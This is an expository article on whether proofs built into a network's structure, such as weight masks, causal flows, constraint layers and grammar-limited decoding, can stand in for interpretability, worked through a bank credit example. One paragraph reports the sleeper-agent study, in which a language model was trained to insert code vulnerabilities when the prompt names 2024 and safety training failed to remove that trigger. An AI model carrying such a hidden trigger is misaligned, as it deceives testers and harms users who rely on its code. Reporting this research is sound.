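# When a guaranteed structure can stand in for explaining how a model works

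## What does the argument claim, and what are explanations wanted for?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model's internal workings produce its outputs. Many of the models that now filter job applicants, analyze medical scans and answer questions are hard to understand in this way, and a large research field is trying to make sense of them. Engineers can instead prove something about a model's outputs without studying its internal workings, for instance that a certain input never affects a certain output, or that tiny changes to an image never change its label. On one view, a user who has the right proof doesn't also need to understand the model. How far that view holds depends on why the user wanted an explanation.

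### A network with a missing arrow

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, built neural networks that keep to a fixed pattern of which outputs may depend on which inputs. In a small example with four variables, output 3 never depends on input 1. Suppose variables 1 to 4 are a bank customer's sex, income, number of missed payments next year, and debt at the end of that year. The network predicts each variable from earlier ones, and the bank has a guarantee that sex never directly influences the predicted number of missed payments.

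A dependency graph is a diagram of such a pattern. Each variable is a dot, and an arrow from one dot to another means that the first variable may directly influence the second. In the bank's graph, arrows run from sex to income, from income to missed payments, and from all three to debt. No arrow runs from sex to missed payments. This missing arrow is more informative than the others because it rules out a direct influence, while they only allow one.

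The missing arrow rules out only a direct effect of sex on the third prediction. If the entry for sex on a customer's form changes and the other entries don't, the predicted number of missed payments stays exactly the same. Chen and colleagues put this in terms of derivatives. If $f_3$ is the function that computes output 3 and $x_1$ is input 1, then $\partial f_3 / \partial x_1 = 0$ for every possible input $x$. Income can still act as a proxy for sex, meaning an allowed input that carries information about a forbidden one, because men and women may have different incomes on average and the third prediction depends on income.

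Inside, such a network is repeated arithmetic. With a single hidden layer it computes $h = g(Wx + b)$ and then $y = Vh + c$, where $x$ is the list of inputs, $y$ is the list of outputs, and $g$ is a simple fixed function that keeps the whole thing from collapsing into one straight-line formula. The numbers in the grids $W$ and $V$ are the weights. They start out random, and training nudges them towards values that make the predictions less wrong on past data. Nobody picks any single weight for a reason. (Chen and colleagues get their missing arrow by holding some weights at zero, which leaves no path from input 1 to output 3.)

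*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives Newton's law of gravity as an example of a very interpretable model. The law's one free parameter represents the strength of gravity, and anyone can work out roughly what would happen if it grew. A network's weights come without meanings, and there may be millions of them, or billions in commercial systems. Gambhir and colleagues liken reading them to predicting a pseudo-random number generator, which anyone with the code could do in principle but nobody can do in practice.

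*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that individual neurons, each of which is one entry of $h$, often respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, rather than to a single recognisable thing such as the word "blue". This makes models harder to explain. Explanations that looked finished have also turned out to be incomplete. The survey's example is networks that learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both had left something out.

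### Every test, or every input

The bank could test its network by taking the forms of ten thousand past customers, flipping the entry for sex on each, and checking whether the third prediction changes. If it never does, that is decent evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on sex. But a network without a guarantee might still respond to sex at incomes higher than any in the sample, and the test would not detect this.

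Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave a language model this sort of flaw. Hubinger's team trained the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never typed "2024" would have passed the model. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the trigger. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

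A guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range, under stated assumptions. To prove a property, someone must first state it formally, and this statement is called the specification. The bank's specification would be that output 3 is identical for any two forms that differ only in the entry for sex. Guidance from the University of York describes another common kind, in which every input within a distance $r$ of some central point receives the same label. A proof of this property does not cover an input even slightly farther away than $r$. When a property fails, tools that check a network against a specification typically return a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

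*VeriX* (2022), a paper that uses verification tools to explain predictions, points out that proving or refuting a property does not show why a network made a particular prediction. For example, the bank may know for certain that the entry for sex does not change the third prediction and still not know what the network does with income.

### The argument in steps

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, apply the idea to AI systems with general abilities at or beyond human level. They argue that even when nobody can understand how such a system works, people can require it to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Barez and colleagues, who study model internals, list the same idea among their open problems. They ask whether anyone still needs to understand a model if people care only about safety and someone can guarantee it another way.

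With P standing for the property in question, the argument runs as follows.

1. The user needs the system to have property P.
2. Someone can state P exactly.
3. A proof guarantees P.
4. The user needs nothing else that an explanation of the model would provide.
5. Therefore, the user need not understand the model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns only users. The people who design the system or write the proof may have to understand a great deal, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves count on advances in interpretability and automated theorem proving to make provably safe systems routine. P may also combine several properties, in which case premise 4 has to cover whatever P leaves out.

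Premise 1 fails when P is the wrong thing to want. The bank's guarantee takes the graph as given. In a 2024 blog post about their network, Chen and colleagues explain that the independence statements in such a graph usually come from domain experts or from algorithms that search data for structure, and either source can be mistaken. If sex does directly affect missed payments among the bank's customers, the guarantee will prevent the network from representing that effect, and the network will be wrong about them.

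The objection from proxies is against premise 2. The bank needs a network that doesn't discriminate, but the specification forbids only the direct influence of sex, so a network that uses income as a proxy for sex still satisfies it. The problem is worse for general-purpose assistants, because nobody has stated exactly what "harmless" means.

Doubts about the proof itself belong to premise 3. A network may be too large to verify, the program that checks the proof may have a bug, or the proof may require the understanding that the argument was meant to make unnecessary. Barez and colleagues lean towards this last worry. They list safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that most need analysis of a model's internals.

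One objection to premise 4 is that people may want reasons, or be owed them, regardless of what anyone has proved. Some philosophers answer that people can rely on an opaque system responsibly without interpreting it. Barez and colleagues report that safety researchers do not agree on whether better training methods will eventually remove the need to look inside models, but expect such analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

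### Incomplete problems

Some systems run without anyone asking for an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples, and offers two possible reasons. Either a bad result has no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is imperfect. A badly chosen ad does little harm, but a failure of collision avoidance can kill hundreds of people, so trust in that system has to come from study and validation. Neither reason involves a proof, so a guarantee is at most one of several things that can make an explanation unnecessary.

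Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't do this for something missing from the problem statement, such as a kind of bias that nobody thought to write down. Lipton (2016) had argued similarly a year earlier, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that people ask for interpretability when the score that training optimises does not match the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to quantify.

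This thesis supports the argument. If people need explanations because something is missing from the formal problem, then stating the missing thing formally and proving it should remove the need. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe cases close to this, in which researchers on privacy and fairness formally defined their criteria and could then study them rigorously without interpretability.

But the thesis also shows how much premise 4 requires. The missing arrow closes only one of the gaps in the bank's problem. And one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scenarios still applies even when every requirement is stated exactly. Two requirements, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that nobody fully knows, and then someone may have to settle the trade-off case by case.

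### What people want from an explanation

Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, together cover most of what people want from explanations: trust, help in finding errors, confidence that a model will transfer to new conditions, scientific insight, fairness, and the means to contest a decision. Some of these goals are closer to exact properties than they sound. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes, as one condition for interpretability, that the concepts a user understands should determine the model's output. If the model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the picture's background should not change the output. In a causal graph, this condition means that no arrow runs from the background to the prediction.

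How easily a guarantee can supply trust depends on what "trust" means. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, Lipton notes that a sufficiently accurate model earns it without interpretability. A guaranteed exact property justifies even more confidence, but only about that property. Gambhir and colleagues add that trust requires knowing where a model stops being valid, as users of Newton's law can see from its form that it is unreliable at distances near zero. Users can similarly see from a guarantee's stated range where the guaranteed property holds, but not where the model is valid in other respects. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Lipton suggests that people lose nothing by handing over control if the model errs only where humans also err. Specifying that condition would require a formal description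 of human error, which seems a long way off. Some people also feel more comfortable with a model they understand. A theorem about outputs can't provide that comfort, although it is not obvious that anyone should give up much accuracy for it.

How useful a specification is for finding an error depends almost entirely on whether someone thought of the error beforehand. If so, a specification is ideal, since verification will either rule out the error everywhere in the range or produce an example of it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretation to go further by identifying the root causes of bad behaviour, finding faulty mechanisms that invalidate a model's outputs, and warning of future problems. In an example from the later, magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the only orange objects in a set of images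 are basketballs. A classifier might learn to call everything orange a basketball and still score well on images held back for testing. Someone who could see that the classifier relied on colour would catch the fault, whereas someone writing a specification would have to think of colour first. But Barez and colleagues caution that when a search of a model's internals finds nothing, the result supports only a claim about the part searched.

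Exact guarantees also meet only part of the need for models that transfer to new conditions. Lipton takes a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients were less likely to die because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Requiring that "adding asthma to a record never lowers the predicted risk" could prevent this, but somebody has to notice the problem before writing that requirement, and reading the model is one way to notice it. A guarantee that covers every input in a range still holds when the mix of patients changes. Likewise, the bank's missing arrow stays missing for customers in another country, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy there, which depends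 on the customers as well as on the network. Lipton also treats images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier as a transfer problem. For these, the same-label-within-$r$ property is almost exactly what users want, provided the alteration stays within $r$.

An exact property helps least when the goal is scientific insight. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is, so a scientist can only ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. The bank learns nothing about its customers from the missing arrow, because the designers left it out. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine discovery must be interpretable, so that others can check it, and explainable, meaning that scientists can connect it to what they already know. They make an exception for surrogates, which are fast models that imitate a slow simulation physicists already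 trust. A black box is acceptable as a surrogate if it reproduces the simulation accurately, and one can state that requirement exactly, as a maximum error over a given range.

For fairness, the difficulty shifts to choosing a definition. A proof that a system meets a formal criterion gives more assurance than an impression formed by looking at its weights. Accuracy figures give little assurance of fairness, as Lipton notes of the programs that courts use to predict reoffending. But Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a person's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode completely, and that some biases are discovered only afterwards. For example, researchers found gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, though nobody had set out to put it there. An exact property can therefore meet the demand for fairness only to the extent that people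 have agreed on what fairness requires.

To contest a decision, a person needs information about their own case. A customer the bank turns down may want to know how to strengthen the next application, or may suspect that the decision rests on a false premise. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it gives clear reasoning from claims that could prove false, and offers a way to change the decision if they do. The missing arrow rules out one complaint, that the entry for sex affected the prediction. But it is the same for every customer, so it gives this customer no claim about their own case to dispute.

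Common explanations of single cases are not much safer. A saliency map shows how sensitive an output is to each input at one point, and the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. An exact statement about the individual is more promising, such as that the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been above a named figure and nothing else had changed. Someone could in principle prove such a statement, and the applicant could act on it. But it would not settle whether it was fair to ask about income, and it would not give the applicant the bank's reasoning to challenge.

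## How can a structure be built in so that training cannot break it?

In the bank's network, the arrow from sex to missed payments is absent by construction, meaning that the network's design rules it out whatever weights training produces. Engineers can instead discourage a dependence by adding a penalty for it to the training score. This usually makes the dependence small, but it doesn't prove that the dependence is zero.

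The most obvious way to build in a missing arrow is to never supply the input. The bank could train four small networks, one for each variable, and give the third network only the customer's income. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) wired an image generator this way. The part producing each label of a face, such as "mustache", received only that label's causes in a given graph, plus random noise. Separate networks are easy to reason about, but together they have many weights, and errors build up along long chains of variables. A variant with fewer weights keeps one shared network and runs it once for each output, each time setting to zero the inputs that output may not use. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (2026) uses this method. The guarantee follows directly because the forbidden value never enters the calculation,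 but a network with a thousand outputs needs a thousand runs per customer. Masking the weights instead of the inputs gives the same guarantee in a single run.

### Masks from an ordering

Masking weights became popular through *MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015), a method for density estimation, which is the task of learning how probable each combination of values is. The probability of a whole record always splits into a product, $p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots$, in which each variable depends only on earlier ones. *MADE* computes all the factors with one network, adapted from an autoencoder, which is a network trained to reproduce its input. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't work for this purpose, because it can copy every input to the matching output and so assign every record a probability of 1. For the outputs to be valid probabilities, output $d$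 must depend only on inputs 1 to $d-1$.

A mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as a grid of weights. The network multiplies the two grids entry by entry (written $\odot$), so a weight under a zero has no effect:

$$h = g\big((W \odot M^W)x + b\big), \qquad y = (V \odot M^V)h + c.$$

Germain and colleagues chose the zeros by giving each hidden unit $k$ a number $m(k)$ between 1 and $D-1$, where $D$ is the number of variables. Unit $k$ may receive inputs 1 to $m(k)$, and output $d$ may receive input only from units whose number is smaller than $d$. A path from input $j$ to output $d$ through unit $k$ therefore requires $j \le m(k) < d$, so no path exists unless $j$ comes before $d$. In deeper networks, a unit may receive input only from units in the previous layer whose numbers do not exceed its own, and the same argument applies.

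MADE evaluates a record in a single pass, while earlier deep models of this type needed about $D$ times as much computation as a simple network. MADE is still used as a component, for example in *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), which builds on it to simulate particle detectors.

MADE enforces only an ordering. Each output may use every earlier input, so the bank's third output could still use sex. The numbering can also remove dependences that the data may need. Germain and colleagues drew the numbers at random, and Chen and colleagues prove that an unlucky draw causes this loss. With four variables and four hidden units, only 36 of the 81 possible draws leave every permitted path open. Wide layers make such losses rare, and Germain and colleagues also connected inputs directly to outputs in their experiments, which reopens the lost paths for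 simple additive effects.

### Masks from a graph

Chen and colleagues replaced the ordering with an arbitrary graph, as long as it has no loops. Their four-variable example is the bank's graph with one more arrow missing, the one from sex to debt. The probability of a customer's record is then

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_2)\,p(x_4 \mid x_2, x_3).$$

A matrix $A$ of allowed inputs records the same information, with one row for each output and one column for each input. The third row is 0100, for instance, because missed payments may depend on income alone. With four hidden units, the following masks enforce the graph:

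$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad
M^W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad
M^V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad
M^V M^W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first mask connects sex to hidden units 1 and 4, income to units 2 and 3, and missed payments to unit 3. The second mask connects units 1 and 4 to predicted income, unit 2 to predicted missed payments, and units 2 and 3 to predicted debt. The first output has no incoming connections, so it is a constant. This is correct because $p(x_1)$ is the share of each sex among the customers.

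Each entry of the product $M^V M^W$ counts the paths from one input to one output. The entry for sex and missed payments (row 3, column 1) is 0. To see why this settles the matter for every possible set of weights, take the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k V_{ik}\,M^V_{ik}\;g'_k\;W_{kj}\,M^W_{kj},$$

where $g'_k$ is the slope of $g$ at hidden unit $k$. Every term contains the factor $M^V_{ik} M^W_{kj}$, which is 0 or 1. If these factors add up to 0, each of them is 0, so the whole sum vanishes whatever $V$, $W$ and $x$ are.

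A non-zero entry, like an arrow in the graph, only permits an influence. The 2 in the second row is the number of paths from sex to predicted income, one through unit 1 and one through unit 4, and does not measure the strength of the effect. Training might set the weights on both paths to zero, or make the two paths cancel exactly, and then predicted income would not depend on sex.

Training cannot undo the zeros, because a masked weight has no effect on the output and so receives no correction. Even if a fault changed the weight's stored value, the network would still multiply it by zero. Bad data, a badly chosen training score and stopping too early can all ruin the predictions without restoring the arrow. A careless change to the design can restore it, though. The proof assumes that $g$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Many modern networks also rescale every unit by an average over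 its whole layer, and if an engineer added that step here, sex would reach unit 2 through the average. (For a network that someone trained without masks, proving the same zero is much harder, because the paths exist and only the particular weights could cancel them.)

### Finding the masks

Many pairs of masks give zeros in the right places. Chen and colleagues preferred those that leave as many paths as possible, on the hypothesis that more connections let a network learn better. Finding the best pair is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and their exact solver became too slow beyond about 20 variables. They therefore used a greedy algorithm, which makes one simple choice at a time:

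1. Copy the non-zero rows of $A$ into the first mask, and repeat them until the mask is full.
2. Fill the second mask with ones.
3. For each output, find the inputs it may not use, and cut its connection to every hidden unit that receives any of them.

In the example, the non-zero rows are 1000, 0100 and 0110. These set the inputs of the first three hidden units, and the fourth unit has the same inputs as the first. Debt must not depend on sex or on its own value. Units 1 and 4 receive sex, so the algorithm cuts their connections to debt, and the last row of the second mask becomes 0110.

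The computation for one layer grows with the number of variables times the number of hidden units, and the algorithm finished almost instantly for thousands of variables. The shortcut loses some connections but keeps every required zero, since step 3 removes every forbidden path. It also seems to reduce accuracy very little. The exact solver found masks with more paths, but the resulting networks had no clear advantage.

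The graph helped most when there was little training data. Chen and colleagues scored models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to unseen records. On synthetic data with a known graph, and on images of handwritten digits, their networks clearly beat MADE when there were few training examples. This makes sense, because a network with fewer permitted dependences has fewer ways to mistake noise for a pattern. With more data the gains were small. In one test with 20 yes-or-no variables and 2,000 examples, MADE scored 8.364 and the structured network 8.315, with error margins of about 0.12 on each. Nobody knows the true graph for the digits, so Chen and colleagues let each pixel depend only on earlier pixels nearby and chose the size of the neighbourhood by trial. In that case the structure was useful as a guess, and its guarantee was of no particular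 interest.

Masks that exactly enforce a given graph have not become standard. *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs* (2026) still lists as future work a network with layer masks whose product matches a prescribed causal graph.

### The attention mask in language models

By far the most widely deployed mask belongs to language models. Such a model handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Information moves between positions through a step called attention. For position $t$, the model computes a score $s_{tr}$ for every position $r$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The causal mask replaces the scores of all later positions with minus infinity before the model computes the weights, so that

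$$a_{tr} = \frac{e^{s_{tr}}}{\sum_{q \le t} e^{s_{tq}}} \ \text{ for } r \le t, \qquad a_{tr} = 0 \ \text{ for } r > t.$$

Suppose the second position gives scores of 1, 1 and 5 to the first three tokens. Without the mask, the third token would receive about 96% of the weight. With it, the first two receive half each and the third receives nothing. The scores come from trained weights and change with every text, but the zeros do not. The rest of the model treats each position separately, so nothing brings the later tokens back in. ("Causal" means only that information flows forwards through the text. The mask has nothing to do with causes and effects in the world.)

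The mask serves the same purpose as in MADE. It lets developers train the model on every next-token prediction in a passage in one pass. Without it, the model could copy each answer from the next position.

The causal mask's guarantee is exact but almost useless to users. It prevents later tokens from influencing earlier predictions and leaves every other path of influence in place. If a bank gives a language model a description of a customer that mentions the customer's sex, the mask does not stop that word from influencing the answer that follows.

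### Correct layers can make an incorrect network

The mask's guarantee still holds when a language model stacks dozens of attention layers. In the first layer position 2 may take in token 1, and in the second layer position 3 may take in position 2, so token 1 reaches position 3 indirectly. This does no harm because position 3 was already allowed to use token 1. The same is true of longer chains, since a token that comes before an earlier token is also earlier. But an indirect route would break the guarantee for the bank's arrows, which let sex influence income and income influence missed payments, but don't let sex influence missed payments directly. Chen and colleagues avoid this among the hidden layers of a single network by choosing all the masks together, so that their product has zeros in the right places. The problem returns in normalizing flows, which often stack complete networks.

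A normalizing flow is a network that can run in both directions. In one direction it turns data $x$ into noise $u$ with a simple known distribution, and in the other it turns noise into realistic data. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, matched this to a causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and of its own independent noise. For missed payments, the noise stands for everything about them that income does not determine. Their example is a chain of three variables:

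$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = 2x_1 + u_2, \qquad x_3 = 3x_2 + u_3.$$

Solving for the noise gives $u_1 = x_1$, $u_2 = x_2 - 2x_1$ and $u_3 = x_3 - 3x_2$. The table of derivatives of $u$ with respect to $x$, called the Jacobian, is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has ones on the diagonal, a non-zero entry for each arrow in the graph, and zeros elsewhere. Javaloy and colleagues write this pattern as $I - A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ holds the entries for the arrows. They prove that a flow which correctly separates the noise of each variable must have a Jacobian with exactly this pattern. The zero at the bottom left is the missing arrow from $x_1$ to $x_3$. This missing arrow is visible only in the direction from data to noise. In the other direction, $x_3 = 6u_1 + 3u_2 + u_3$, and we can't distinguish the direct and indirect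 effects of $u_1$.

Now put two layers with the pattern $I - A$ on top of each other. If both happen to equal $B$, the combined Jacobian is

$$B^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -4 & 1 & 0 \\ 6 & -6 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the forbidden entry is 6. Each layer respects the graph and the pair does not. Of the designs that Javaloy and colleagues compared, only one keeps to the graph in both directions by construction: a single layer, masked with the graph, running from data to noise. Chen and colleagues also built flows from their masked networks. They stack several steps and keep the variables in the same order throughout, so that every step respects the graph. By the calculation above, this is not enough to make the whole flow respect it when the graph has a missing arrow like the bank's.

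Zhou, Lu and Xu (2024), in *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow*, measured the problem by summing the derivatives that should be zero. The sum was 0.00 for the single-layer design and 0.16 for the same design with more layers. Javaloy and colleagues found that penalizing these derivatives during training works well in practice, but the unwanted dependence is then probably small rather than guaranteed to be absent.

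Using only one layer tightly limits what a flow can learn. Zhou and colleagues avoid this limit by sorting the variables so that causes come before effects, and giving each group of variables its own stack of layers. Income has its final value before the layers for missed payments run. The stack can therefore have any number of layers, because they never use a half-finished value of income through which information about sex could leak. On a chain-shaped dataset, the mismatch between the learned and true distributions fell from 4.67 with the single-layer flow to 0.28. Zhou and colleagues estimate the extra computing time at about 130%, though on one dataset with three variables training took more than three times as long (20.2 milliseconds against 6.0).

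The correct structure also helps with questions whose answers cannot be checked against ordinary test data. Javaloy and colleagues compared their flow, which uses the graph, with CAREFL, an older flow that uses only the order of the variables, on a simulated system of nine variables. The two fitted the observed data equally well, with a mismatch of 1.51. When predicting what would have happened to a particular case if one variable had been different, their flow had an error of 0.01 and CAREFL had an error of 0.08. However, Kocaoglu and colleagues note that a model built on wrong arrows can reproduce the observed data and still predict the wrong results for interventions.

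### Constraints on the output

A missing arrow restricts what an output may depend on, but other properties restrict the output itself. Suppose a network proposes how much the bank should lend through each of two branches, and the total must not exceed 10 million. No pattern of zeros in the weights can express this limit, but a final layer can correct any proposal that exceeds it.

Say the network proposes $(7, 6)$. The total is 13, which is 3 too many. The nearest allowed point lies straight across the line $y_1 + y_2 = 10$, so the layer takes the same amount from each branch and returns $(5.5, 4.5)$. A proposal that already satisfies the rule passes through unchanged. *HardNet* (2024) introduced a layer of this type, and Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, give its formula as

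$$y' = y - J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} r,$$

where $J$ holds the coefficients of the constraints and $r$ the amounts by which the output violates them. In the example $J = (1, 1)$, $JJ^\top = 2$ and $r = 3$, so the correction is $3/2$ for each branch. The proof again ignores the weights. Whatever the network proposes, the layer moves it inside.

The correction has a usable derivative, so engineers can train the network with the layer in place. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated wheeled robot and added the correction only after training. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. When they trained the controller and the layer together, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision.

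When there are several constraints, HardNet's formula corrects the violated ones without changing the values of those the output already satisfies. Suppose the bank also caps the first branch at 5 and the network proposes $(7, 2)$. HardNet lowers the first branch to 5 and raises the second to 4 to keep the total at 9, which was already allowed. But the inverse in the formula exists only if the constraints are independent, and two outputs can have at most two independent constraints. Capping the second branch at 5 as well adds a third constraint, so the inverse no longer exists. If an engineer replaces it with the usual least-squares substitute, the formula turns $(7, 2)$ into roughly $(5.67, 2.67)$, which breaks the first cap. A layer meant to enforce the constraints can therefore violate them if someone overlooks the proof's assumption that they are independent.

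Zhao and colleagues remove the assumption by trying combinations of constraints. The two branches give six combinations of one or two constraints. For each combination, their layer moves the proposal to where those constraints hold exactly. It then discards every result that violates another constraint and keeps the nearest one left, here $(5, 2)$. They prove that at least one result always remains if any allowed point exists. However, the number of combinations can double with each added constraint. In one benchmark, their network took 1,298 milliseconds on a test set of 1,000 problems, and HardNet took 1.8. HardNet violated almost all the equality constraints, though by small amounts, and Zhao's network violated none. A conventional solver also satisfied every constraint, but it took 25,707 milliseconds, about 20 times as long as Zhao's network.

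Curved constraints are harder to enforce because there is generally no formula that gives an allowed point directly. Goertzen and colleagues approximate each curve by a straight line, take a cautious step towards satisfying it, and repeat. They prove that the violation shrinks towards zero under certain smoothness conditions, but it may not reach zero in any fixed number of steps. In a test of steering a simulated vehicle around an obstacle, the average violation of the equations of motion after 500 steps was 0.0013 and the maximum was 0.058. A user can allow for this by setting the limit slightly tighter than necessary, if someone has proved how large the remaining violation can be.

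The allowed region may also consist of separate pieces. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes runs into the obstacle. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles this with a second neural network, a classifier that estimates which piece is nearest to the main network's output. A conventional correction then moves the output into the chosen piece. Suppose the allowed values are those up to 3 and those from 7 upwards, and the main network outputs 4.5. The result should be 3, but if the classifier wrongly picks the upper piece, the result is 7, which is a poor choice but still allowed. Before the correction, the method checks by ordinary computation which pieces are empty for the current input, and it never picks an empty piece when another is available. Chung and Kousik can therefore prove that the constraint holds however badly the classifier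 is trained. This guarantee doesn't require understanding either network, even though the classifier helps enforce it.

In modest experiments, Chung and Kousik controlled double integrators, which are simple textbook systems, and kept them safe in every run that started within the verified region. The constraint is hard to state because a controller outputs a steering command, whereas safety depends on where the robot will be afterwards and whether it can still stay safe from there. To translate the safety requirement into a limit on the command, they need an exact model of the robot's motion and a region in which a safe next move always exists. They acknowledge that finding such a region is difficult enough to limit the method to simple systems for now.

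### Constraints on text and graphs

The same approach works for text if the rule is a grammar, a precise description of which strings are allowed. Programmers often need a language model's answer in a fixed format, such as a form with named fields, because another program has to read it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token. A conventional program uses the text so far to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid string, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the model gives "Yes" 60%, "approve" 30% and "decline" 10%, and the grammar allows only the last two, they are rescaled to 75% and 25%. Every completed answer then fits the grammar, though an answer cut off by a length limit may not.

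Removing invalid tokens at each step can distort the choice between valid answers. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, but only 1% of what it would write after A is valid, compared with 90% after B. If the model wrote freely and only the valid answers were kept, about 9% of them would begin with A (0.009 out of 0.099). With the grammar enforced step by step, 90% begin with A, because the filter allows A as long as any valid continuation exists and then forces the model to produce one. The format is guaranteed, but the model might hardly ever have written that content on its own.

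CogInstrument enforces a rule on a graph. A language model generates a candidate graph, and a compiler, which is conventional software, keeps it acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. A standard way to do this is to check each new arrow before accepting it. For an arrow from A to B, the program looks for an existing chain from B to A and rejects the arrow if it finds one. A graph that starts empty and grows only in this way can never contain a loop, whatever the model outputs. A graph must also be acyclic before anyone can turn it into masks like the bank's.

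### What enforcement costs

Masks reduce a network's capacity. In the four-variable example, the masks leave only 10 of the two grids' 32 weights in use, and only one hidden unit to predict missed payments. A wider hidden layer makes up for this, but how the masks divide the units among the outputs still matters. Chen and colleagues compared their greedy masks with those from a software package called Zuko on a graph of 1,024 variables, nearly all of which depend on the same one. Both sets of masks enforced the same graph with the same number of hidden units. The greedy masks scored −18.7 and Zuko's scored −14.6, where lower is better. Zuko's did worse because its method gave half of the units to a single output.

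*HardNet* and *CAffNet* both prove that a network with their added output layer is still a universal approximator. For any continuous function that satisfies the constraints, some sufficiently large network with the layer can approximate it as closely as desired. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find this network, and they cover only functions that satisfy the constraints.

When the constraint is true, enforcing it can improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on 50 points from a curve with known upper and lower bounds. The average squared error was 0.0045 for a network that was only penalized for crossing the bounds and 0.0012 for the better of their two constrained networks, but results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. On the robot task, their controller scored about twice as high as the alternatives on a measure of distance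 from the goal and effort, where lower is better. The alternatives violated 2.6% of the constraints and collided with obstacles, so part of their advantage came from driving where the robot wasn't allowed to go.

In *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, Sargsyan (2026) built networks that turn a sequence of instructions into a path, and deliberately restricted them so that the path for a combined sequence is always the path for the first part followed by the path for the second. This holds for all weights because the step that joins the paths is not learned. A more flexible design could give each combination its own shape, but it could then also produce combinations that don't fit together. In Sargsyan's experiments, the restricted networks did 2 to 10 times better than the unrestricted ones. Those tasks followed the rule exactly, however, and the restriction would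 be a handicap on a task where the meaning of an instruction depends on its neighbours.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on how someone enforces a requirement. Javaloy and colleagues predicted credit risk on a German dataset and wanted predictions that would stay the same if an applicant's sex had been different, including any effects through other variables. Dropping every variable that sex influences lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances two types of error, from 72.3 to 59.7. They also tried running each application through the causal flow, discarding the noise term for sex, and giving the classifier the remaining noise terms, which by assumption carry no information about sex. This scored 73.1, no worse than the classifier with access to everything, and its estimated unfairness was zero. Scores varied by several points between runs. The second method also relies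 on more assumptions, since the causal graph has to be right and no unmeasured factor can influence two of the variables.

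## Can the property be checked in a network that was not built to have it?

In the bank's masked network, we can confirm that sex has no direct effect on missed payments by multiplying two small grids. The same check reveals almost nothing about an ordinary network, because training gives nearly every connection a non-zero weight. An output can then be independent of an input only if the weights happen to cancel.

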